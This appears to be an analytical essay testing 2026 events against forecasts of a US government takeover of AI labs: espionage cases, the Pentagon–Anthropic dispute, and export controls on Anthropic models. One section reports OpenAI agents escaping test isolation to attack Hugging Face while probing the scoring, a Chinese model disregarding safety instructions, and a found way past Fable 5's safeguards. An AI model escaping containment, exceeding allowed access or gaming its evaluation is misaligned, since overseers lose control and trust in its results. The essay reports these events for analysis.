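The clearest espionage case of 2026, that of Linwei Ding, became less certain during the year. Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a private account, according to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During this time he discussed a senior job with one Chinese company and began setting up another of his own. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

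In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of such proof, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

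Ding applied to a government program in Shanghai that recruits technical talent, and wrote in the application that he wanted to help China match the world's best computing infrastructure. But he applied in late 2023, and the timing seems to have mattered a great deal. The judge's order, which Mint quotes in *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was copying the files.

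A jury's finding that Ding stole Google's secrets still stands, but no finding that he spied for China is now in force. Chhabria sentenced him on 1 September to one day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts.

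Even a full conviction would have been a weak trigger. Ding copied the files more than a year before Aschenbrenner published his forecast, and prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, three months before the forecast appeared, so officials learned little from the verdict. Ding also took designs for computing infrastructure, which are valuable, but someone who has them still has to build the machines and train a model.

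The government punished Ding and his business partners but did not change how Google works. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies: Ding's own firm, the startup incubator that had invested in it, and three others linked to the incubator. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Prosecutions and sanctions are the usual American response to commercial theft, and civilian departments handle both.

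### An unproven case at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. Prosecutors allege that he hid the device about two days before the company found it, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*.

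Prosecutors charged the engineer in the OpenAI recording device case with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and did not allege spying in their complaint. In a later filing they called the matter a national-security concern but left open whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both, as AFP reported in *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026).

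In November, prosecutors made broader claims, saying that Alfozan's computer held dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations at OpenAI from September and that he had often been in touch with people connected to the Saudi government. Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. Judge Chhabria, who had also presided over Ding's trial, doubted that Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence for a more serious charge, according to UA.News' *US prosecutors link former OpenAI employee to Saudi authorities* (2026).

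Alfozan was released on bond later that month (Combs 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*). Prosecutors then asked a judge to send him back to jail because of his ties to Saudi Arabia (KQED 2026, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*). No jury has considered the allegations against him.

Even if the prosecutors are right, the case would differ from Aschenbrenner's trigger. He was thinking of China, the main rival, whereas Saudi Arabia is a business partner whose state-backed AI firm has invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI also said it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. Recordings of executives could be valuable to a foreign government, but they would not let it run the company's models.

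Within days, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, implied that the case mattered for national security. It has also encouraged people who want tighter control of staff. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, argued that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information and that the industry has too little federal oversight, Mint reports. Compulsory security clearances, one of Cheng and Katzke's levers, would be an obvious response, but there is no public sign that either the Google or the OpenAI case has led to them.

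### The attack on Hugging Face

The strongest match to any trigger is probably the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, and found less evidence that they were seeking the answers.

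This incident fits two of the four kinds of trigger, since the agents demonstrated a dangerous ability and used it outside their developer's control. But it is milder than the event in AI 2027, in which Agent-4 secretly works against its makers and the company's executives disagree about whether to keep using it. The real incident was a test that went badly wrong, and the company admitted it within days.

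In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (5 August 2026) reported that the administration was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers were attacking its strategy as "ad-hoc". Because the measures are secret, the NSA or the Pentagon may have had a larger part in them than outsiders know.

The states acted more openly. In August, a coalition of them wrote to OpenAI to demand an explanation, and on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to the company. In the Senate, Rand Paul blocked a September bill that would have required companies to include a way to shut down AI agents that slip out of control. According to Mint, he objected to regulating a whole industry that way.

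OpenAI decided on its own to pause part of its training for two weeks. As far as is publicly known, its executives did not have to share power with officials, unlike OpenBrain's executives in AI 2027. Investigators could demand documents from them but could not tell them what to build.

### A Chinese crash program

The fourth trigger, a Chinese crash program to build AGI, has the least public evidence. In such a program, the state would concentrate money, chips and researchers on AGI as fast as it could, as the United States did for the atomic bomb. China is known to treat AI as a national priority and to pay talented people to bring their skills there, as the evidence at Ding's trial showed. But many governments do something similar for industries they care about.

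Chinese models are also becoming more dangerous. According to a report by the security firm Irregular, cited by Mint, a model from China's Z.ai carried out complex simulated cyberattacks and, in other tests, repeatedly disregarded safety instructions. These results are evidence of what one company can build, and they would look much the same whether or not the state had a secret AGI project.

Chinese officials deny that stolen secrets explain the country's progress. After the October sanctions, the commerce ministry attributed the progress to long-term basic research, investment and open cooperation. A government with a secret program would probably say the same, so the denial is hardly evidence either way.

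Suspicion of a Chinese AGI project may be enough to trigger a takeover, even if no such project exists. Fear of a German bomb led to the Manhattan Project, though the Germans never came close to building one. If American intelligence agencies concluded from satellite pictures or intercepted messages that China had started an AGI project, the president might act on their assessment long before outsiders could check it. One public warning sign would be if leading Chinese researchers suddenly stopped publishing. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed in 1942 that the Americans were working on a bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

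### What a match is worth

| Trigger | Event | Date | Government's first publicly known response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of capability | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Treasury and Federal Reserve briefings for banks |
| Demonstration of capability | AI discoveries that weaken some cryptography | Made public 2 December 2026 | Joint statement and NSA advice to upgrade |
| Espionage | Theft of Google's trade secrets (espionage counts thrown out) | 2022–23, verdict January 2026 | Criminal charges in March 2024 |
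| Espionage, alleged | Recording device at OpenAI | Found 30 September 2026 | FBI arrest on 9 October |
| Loss of control | OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | July 2026 | White House work with companies on secret safety measures |
| Rival's crash program | None publicly confirmed | – | – |

Cryptography was the only case in which the Pentagon, the NSA or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence openly led the first response. Three of the four triggers have arguably occurred in some form, but this supports the forecasts less than it seems to, because the events were likely even if no takeover is coming. Models that get better at hacking will eventually alarm someone, and companies with valuable secrets are likely to be targets of theft.

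For example, suppose a reader thinks a takeover is 50 percent likely. She thinks an alarming AI hack in 2026 is 90 percent likely if a takeover is coming and 80 percent likely if it isn't. When the hack happens, her odds of a takeover rise by a factor of 0.9/0.8, and her probability goes from 50 to about 53 percent.

The government's response should change her mind much more. Suppose she thinks a security agency has a 50 percent chance of gaining a lasting new power over AI companies within a year of such a shock if a takeover is coming, and a 10 percent chance if it isn't. If an agency gains that power, her probability of a takeover rises from 50 to about 83 percent. If none does within the year, it falls to about 36 percent.

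That year has not yet passed for any of the 2026 events. The American government took most of 1941 to act on the British finding that an atomic bomb was possible, so a slow reaction doesn't refute the forecast. Forecasters could also fairly argue that these shocks were too small. Nobody is known to have stolen the weights of a leading model, and the agencies see no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography. But that argument would be much more convincing if forecasters said now how severe a shock would have to be.

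To show that an event moved authority to a security agency, an investigator would first have to compare the agency's powers before and after it. Authority would have moved if, for example, the NSA could only advise AI companies in March but could veto their releases in December. The investigator would then need evidence that the event caused the change, such as internal memos, testimony to Congress or successive drafts of an order. Agencies often want a power for years and use the next crisis to get it, in which case the crisis mainly explains the timing.

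Earlier drafts of the June order on testing could help show whether Mythos Preview led to the NSA's role in it. If drafts from before April gave the NSA no role and later ones did, Mythos Preview was probably a large part of the reason. If the NSA was in the drafts all along, the administration's existing plans would better explain the order. An investigator would also have to check whether the NSA kept its new role after the alarm passed, because officials can take over decisions in an emergency and return them to the company a few weeks later.

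## The Pentagon, Anthropic and the Defense Production Act

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. He threatened to either shut the company out of government work or compel it to supply the models if it refused. The dispute is the clearest public example of how a security agency treats a frontier AI company that turns it down. Two courts have disagreed about whether the agency acted lawfully.

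### The contract and the two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's security service vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

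National-security customers got a special version of Claude, called Claude Gov, on looser terms than the public. They could use it to analyze foreign intelligence and to hack foreign networks. The terms always ruled out two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

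In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. An agency might, for example, lawfully hold millions of scattered records that its staff could never read, and a model could turn them into a file on every citizen. He told the department that he was describing how his models behave and fail, not second-guessing its operations. But Anthropic also held that giving up the limits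 would betray its founding purpose, so its objection was partly moral. Amodei offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier.

Hegseth argued that the president and his appointees decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier with its own restrictions has a "veto power" over them. In January he ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. Michael gave a more practical reason in a November CNBC interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic barred its software from battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". His list goes beyond the two limits in Lin's account, perhaps partly because a ban on autonomous weapons seems to cover more when an official has to apply it to a real targeting system.

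Michael also worried that the company might object in the middle of an operation. By his account, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the department could call them to ask for an exception. Later an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned how the military had used Claude in one operation, though Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether a supplier may attach conditions to what it sells. Neither disputed that the Pentagon makes military decisions or that it may buy from someone else. A company that sells the Army rifles has no say in how soldiers use them, whereas software companies routinely set terms when they license their products. Claude resembles both kinds of product, and Congress has not decided which rule should apply.

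### The ultimatum and what followed

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On Thursday Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted.

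At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone doing business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Within days, the Treasury, the health department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had stopped using Claude, though none of them is a security agency.

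OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safety measures in that deal as "safety theater". Yet OpenAI said in July that its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that sound much like those it rejected from Anthropic. Michael's objection to terms that went "beyond what is in the law" may explain the difference. A clause that restates existing law leaves the department's own lawyers to interpret it, while Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more.

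Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote that "we are very close here". The deal fell through, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth chose the designation, so no court has ruled on his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), published the day after the ultimatum, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein set out what the act would have let Hegseth do.

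The Defense Production Act is most commonly used for priority orders. The president can require a company to fill a government order before anyone else's, and agencies regularly buy equipment, software and IT services this way. Under a priority order, an AI company short of computing power would have to process the military's requests first, using the same model it offers other customers.

The act also lets the president require companies to accept contracts they are capable of performing, and allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defense requires. During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminum between military and civilian factories. Officials have barely used it since, so courts have said little about its limits. A company that willfully disobeys an order commits a crime. Rozenshtein expects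 that Anthropic would have complied under protest and asked a judge to suspend the order within days.

In 2023, President Biden used a separate part of the act, which covers information, to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Republicans called that overreach, and Trump later rescinded Biden's order. Hegseth's threat went much further, because companies under Biden's reporting rule could still decide what to build and whom to sell it to.

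Congress has to keep renewing the act. The latest extension Rozenshtein describes ran through September 2026, so the main powers are in force now only if Congress has renewed them since. Without a renewal, the president would lose the power to compel orders and most of the power to demand information. Officials reportedly discussed using the act in November, which suggests they thought the powers were still in force but does not prove that they were. Congress has let the act lapse before, including in late 1990 as the United States prepared for the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush then used other statutes to give military orders priority.

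### The same model on new terms, or a different model

Rozenshtein points out that the Pentagon's demand could have meant two things. The Pentagon might have wanted the existing Claude without the contract's limits, or it might have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer declined certain tasks.

If the government wanted the existing model, it would argue that only the terms of sale had changed, not the weights, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic would argue that the limits were part of its product and that it sold no version of Claude without them. The regulations help both sides, since a company can normally turn down a priority order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks neither side would be sure to win, though the breadth of the allocation power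 arguably favors the government.

Retraining looks much more like ordering a new product, and the government's case there is weaker. By default, the regulations let companies reject orders for things they do not supply. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that if Congress had meant to make companies produce things they don't normally sell, it should have said so clearly. Federal emergency officials read the act more broadly. They can point to 2020, when the first Trump administration invoked it to have General Motors build ventilators. But GM had already agreed to make them with a partner, so the episode did not settle the legal question.

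The government can also cite the act's definition of "services," which includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has recently been skeptical of officials who claim vast powers from vague wording. Rozenshtein compares a retraining order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, saying that Congress had chosen not to grant the power. The FBI relied on a much weaker statute, however, so the Pentagon would start from a better position.

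The government's case for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk makes a Defense Production Act order harder to defend. In court, it successfully argued that Anthropic was a risk partly because it built restrictions into Claude through training. If so, deleting a contract clause would not have given the Pentagon the unrestricted model it wanted. It would have had to order retraining, which is harder to justify under the act. If the limits existed only in the contract, as Lin found, the Pentagon's demand is easier to defend, but the government has less reason to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

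Hegseth may not have needed a strong legal case. As Rozenshtein notes, a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behavior, and most of Anthropic's competitors had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

### Two laws on supply-chain risk

A supply-chain designation lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its systems. Congress created the power in 2010, when it feared that foreign parts and software might bring hidden weaknesses into military networks. The law defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Before using the power, the defense secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

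The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is worded more broadly. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, add harmful functions to it, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. Hegseth used both laws against Anthropic, with different results.

| Date (2026) | Court | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Should the ban stop while the case goes on? | Yes |
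| 8 April | D.C. Circuit appeals court | Should the 2018-act designation stop while the case goes on? | No |
| 27 August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Were the wider ban and the 2010-law designation lawful? | No |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit appeals court | Was the 2018-act designation lawful? | Yes, by 2 to 1 |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit appeals court | Should the court hear the case again? | Undecided as of 20 November |

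In March, Lin wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. In April, when the United States was fighting Iran, the appeals court weighed the dispute differently. It set a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets vital AI during a war.

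Lin's August ruling went against the government on nearly every point. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet the 2010 law's definition. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, dated after the public announcements, in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during combat. By August the government had conceded that Anthropic lacked the access to deployed models to do this. Lin rejected a separate claim that the executive branch had violated the separation of powers, and nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier.

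A month later the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training a model to decline certain tasks counts as "manipulating" it, whatever the company's motive, as The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. He wrote that the department could reasonably fear that a defense system running on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Claude had already refused some government users' requests. Lin had examined one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the commercial model and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

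Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company openly building safety limits into its product. She wrote that under the majority's rule, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national-security threat. The majority's reading does seem broad. A truck with a built-in speed limiter would also count as "manipulated", since the maker deliberately restricted what it can do. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a logistics firm that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a risk.

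The different wording of the two laws can explain why the courts disagreed about the definition, but not why they disagreed about motive. Katsas found that the designation resulted from the failed negotiations, while Lin found that it was meant to punish Anthropic for its speech. The sequence of events fits Katsas's account, since the Pentagon had demanded the same contract term for months. But a failed negotiation normally ends with a canceled contract, and Hegseth also tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that deals with the military. That supports Lin's account, as does his post accusing Anthropic of "arrogance".

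Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former security officials, including former intelligence director Avril Haines, supported the company. They pointed out that Hegseth announced his decision four days before he formally made it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

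Petitions for rehearing by the full court usually fail. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed, because the full court has overturned panel rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The parties were still litigating in late November. Until the full court acts, contractors can't use Claude in the Pentagon work covered by the designation at issue, although Lin's permanent injunction blocks a separate designation under the 2010 law.

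### Dangerous and indispensable

On 24 February Hegseth proposed either expelling Anthropic as a risk or conscripting it as essential. Lin and Rozenshtein both found these positions hard to reconcile, and the Pentagon's conduct made the contradiction look worse. According to Freedom Bunker, the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. By April officials were discussing how to use Mythos, which Michael called "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling.

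The two threats contradict each other if "risk" means that Anthropic might sabotage the military, since it would make no sense to force a suspected saboteur to supply a weapons system. The contradiction largely disappears under the D.C. Circuit's broader meaning, in which a supplier is a risk because it can limit what its product does. A power company that could switch off a hospital would be both essential and a risk to it, and the risk would grow with the hospital's dependence. The Pentagon may have wanted to keep Claude but remove Anthropic's influence over it, and used the two threats as different ways to do that. But this doesn't explain why Hegseth then banned defense contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

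On the scale from customer to owner, the Pentagon stayed a customer, though one that could impose an unusually heavy penalty on suppliers who refused. It could not stop Anthropic from releasing models to the public or tell the company what to build. Losing Pentagon work did not cripple Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion. An order to sell Claude without limits would have moved the Pentagon partway to being a director, and an order to retrain Claude would have made it one.

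The September ruling still gives the department more leverage over the next company. Executives who negotiate a military contract now know that they may lose their other defense customers if they insist on a safety limit. If they give in, the Pentagon will have more influence over the design of frontier models without using the Defense Production Act. This fits the forecasts of gradual control fairly well, but it fits Aschenbrenner's less well because the Pentagon pushed away a leading lab that resisted.

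### Seizure, compensation and speech

A president who wanted to take a model outright would face an obstacle in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a 1952 Supreme Court decision. In April of that year, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The reason was military, though the Commerce Department is a civilian agency. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that Truman had no power to seize the mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's authority had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

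Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has been the most influential. He reasoned that a president is strongest when he acts with Congress's authorization and weakest when he acts against its will. When Congress has been silent, the outcome depends on the circumstances. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants during labor disputes and decided against it, so Truman's case was weak.

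The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, so a president who sent officers to collect Anthropic's weights could not rely on the current act. A surviving provision in the Selective Service law lets a president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders. Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and government lawyers would struggle to apply it to model weights. Congress could grant the missing authority in a new statute, and might do so quickly after a severe enough shock.

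The government must pay even for a lawful seizure, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" for private property taken for public use. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government pay a coal company for losses during a wartime takeover of its mine. In 1984 it held that trade secrets can also count as property, so copying a model's weights could require compensation even if the company kept the original. The government could still take over a company, but the compensation requirement makes a forced purchase less attractive than a contract.

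The First Amendment matters most for an order to retrain Claude. The Supreme Court ruled in 1943 that schools can't make children salute the flag, and it has since applied the principle against compelled speech widely. If choosing how a model responds is like editing a newspaper, an order to remove its refusals would make the company express something it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the court accepted that some algorithmic decisions about what to show people are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. Anthropic would have a much weaker speech claim against an order that changed only its contract terms, since Claude's answers would stay the same. These limits all concern compulsion, so they would hardly affect a joint venture of the kind Aschenbrenner expects, which the companies would have agreed to.

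### Pressure on Nvidia's board

The Defense Production Act came up again in November 2026, this time over who should run the chipmaker Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after reports about his private life. The board said days later that it did not plan to bring him back, then unanimously reinstated him on 23 November.

The Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the act as leverage over Nvidia's board that weekend. The Post's account, summarized in Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, came from three unnamed people familiar with the debate. The officials reportedly argued that Nvidia was critical to national security and needed Huang back. The act offers no clear way to install a chief executive. But one source, a Trump administration official, said it could serve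 as a warning, because the Pentagon could use it to make Nvidia shift more of its production to military projects. That could have cut into Nvidia's profits.

An unnamed Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place. The Post's sources did not know whether anyone had conveyed the threat to Nvidia or Trump. A person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not seen the talks as a threat. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Post that the law does not support tying Nvidia up in government contracts. He thought export controls would be more effective, according to The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*.

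There is better evidence that the White House pressed the board. Trump said he had spoken to the directors himself, and Vice President JD Vance worked to assure them that the administration did not see Huang as a security risk. Nvidia acknowledged receiving input from senior levels of government.

Choosing who runs a company is a director's or owner's role, so this episode went further up the scale than the Anthropic dispute, though only for one decision. The government got the chief executive it wanted at a company it did not control, apparently without issuing any order. The president and vice president took most of the visible action, and the Pentagon's role remains disputed. The episode therefore supports forecasts of growing state influence over AI companies more than forecasts that security agencies will exercise that influence.

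## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's two newest models off the market, which the Pentagon, as a customer, had no power to do. The department used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model.

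### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday, 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, especially against requests that could help hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations to use in defending software. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the release several times and nobody had objected.

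Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about another matter. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), he mentioned that researchers at Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

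Accounts of Friday, 12 June, differ. An official quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. Both accounts could be true if officials spent the morning asking and then set a deadline. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a copy of a Politico report, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

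The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get government permission before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. Anthropic shut both models off for every customer that night. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, reported that his script, which sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute, stopped getting replies at 9:59 p.m.

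### The negotiations

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went through the models' behavior line by line with government specialists, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already solved the problem. But the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, did not think the first changes were good enough.

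Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers than before.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved American organizations. On 30 June he withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day. According to his letter, described in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these models and future ones. Anthropic also promised to set aside staff and computing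 power for government testing.

### Anthropic's objections

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, which found the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding.

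These are Anthropic's tests of its own models, but some outsiders agreed with the results. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected to the ban, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). The government also ran tests but did not publish them.

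Officials had a stronger case for the order than the reported flaws suggest. Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, so the public version was safe only as long as its safeguards worked. A small breach that did little harm might still be a sign that someone would soon find a large one. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a method that defeated the safeguards broadly. It relied on making such methods hard to find and on monitoring users closely enough to stop an attack quickly. Whether the order was reasonable depends largely on how far officials should have trusted that plan, and the public evidence, which covers one narrow method, isn't enough to answer that question.

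Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay that month. But Anthropic wanted Congress to create that power, with a fair and open process based on technical facts. Instead it got a letter that did not explain the danger in any detail.

### A license requirement by letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security administers the detailed rules. Selling an item abroad without a required license can lead to fines or prison.

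The bureau normally changes its rules by publishing them. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, notifying it that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The letter is confidential and takes effect immediately, without public comment. The bureau had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited two provisions. One, in the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

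Under a rule on deemed exports, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule doesn't count U.S. citizens and permanent residents as foreigners. If a Canadian engineer in San Francisco who has no green card copies the design files for a controlled machine at work, the law treats her employer as having exported the design to Canada, even though the files never left the United States.

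### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The order let Americans keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them. An internet address shows roughly where a customer is, but it can't identify foreign nationals in the United States. Many people also use Claude through other companies' software, so Anthropic may have no direct contact with them. The order took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties, and the only sure way to obey it was to turn off both models for everyone. The ban also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

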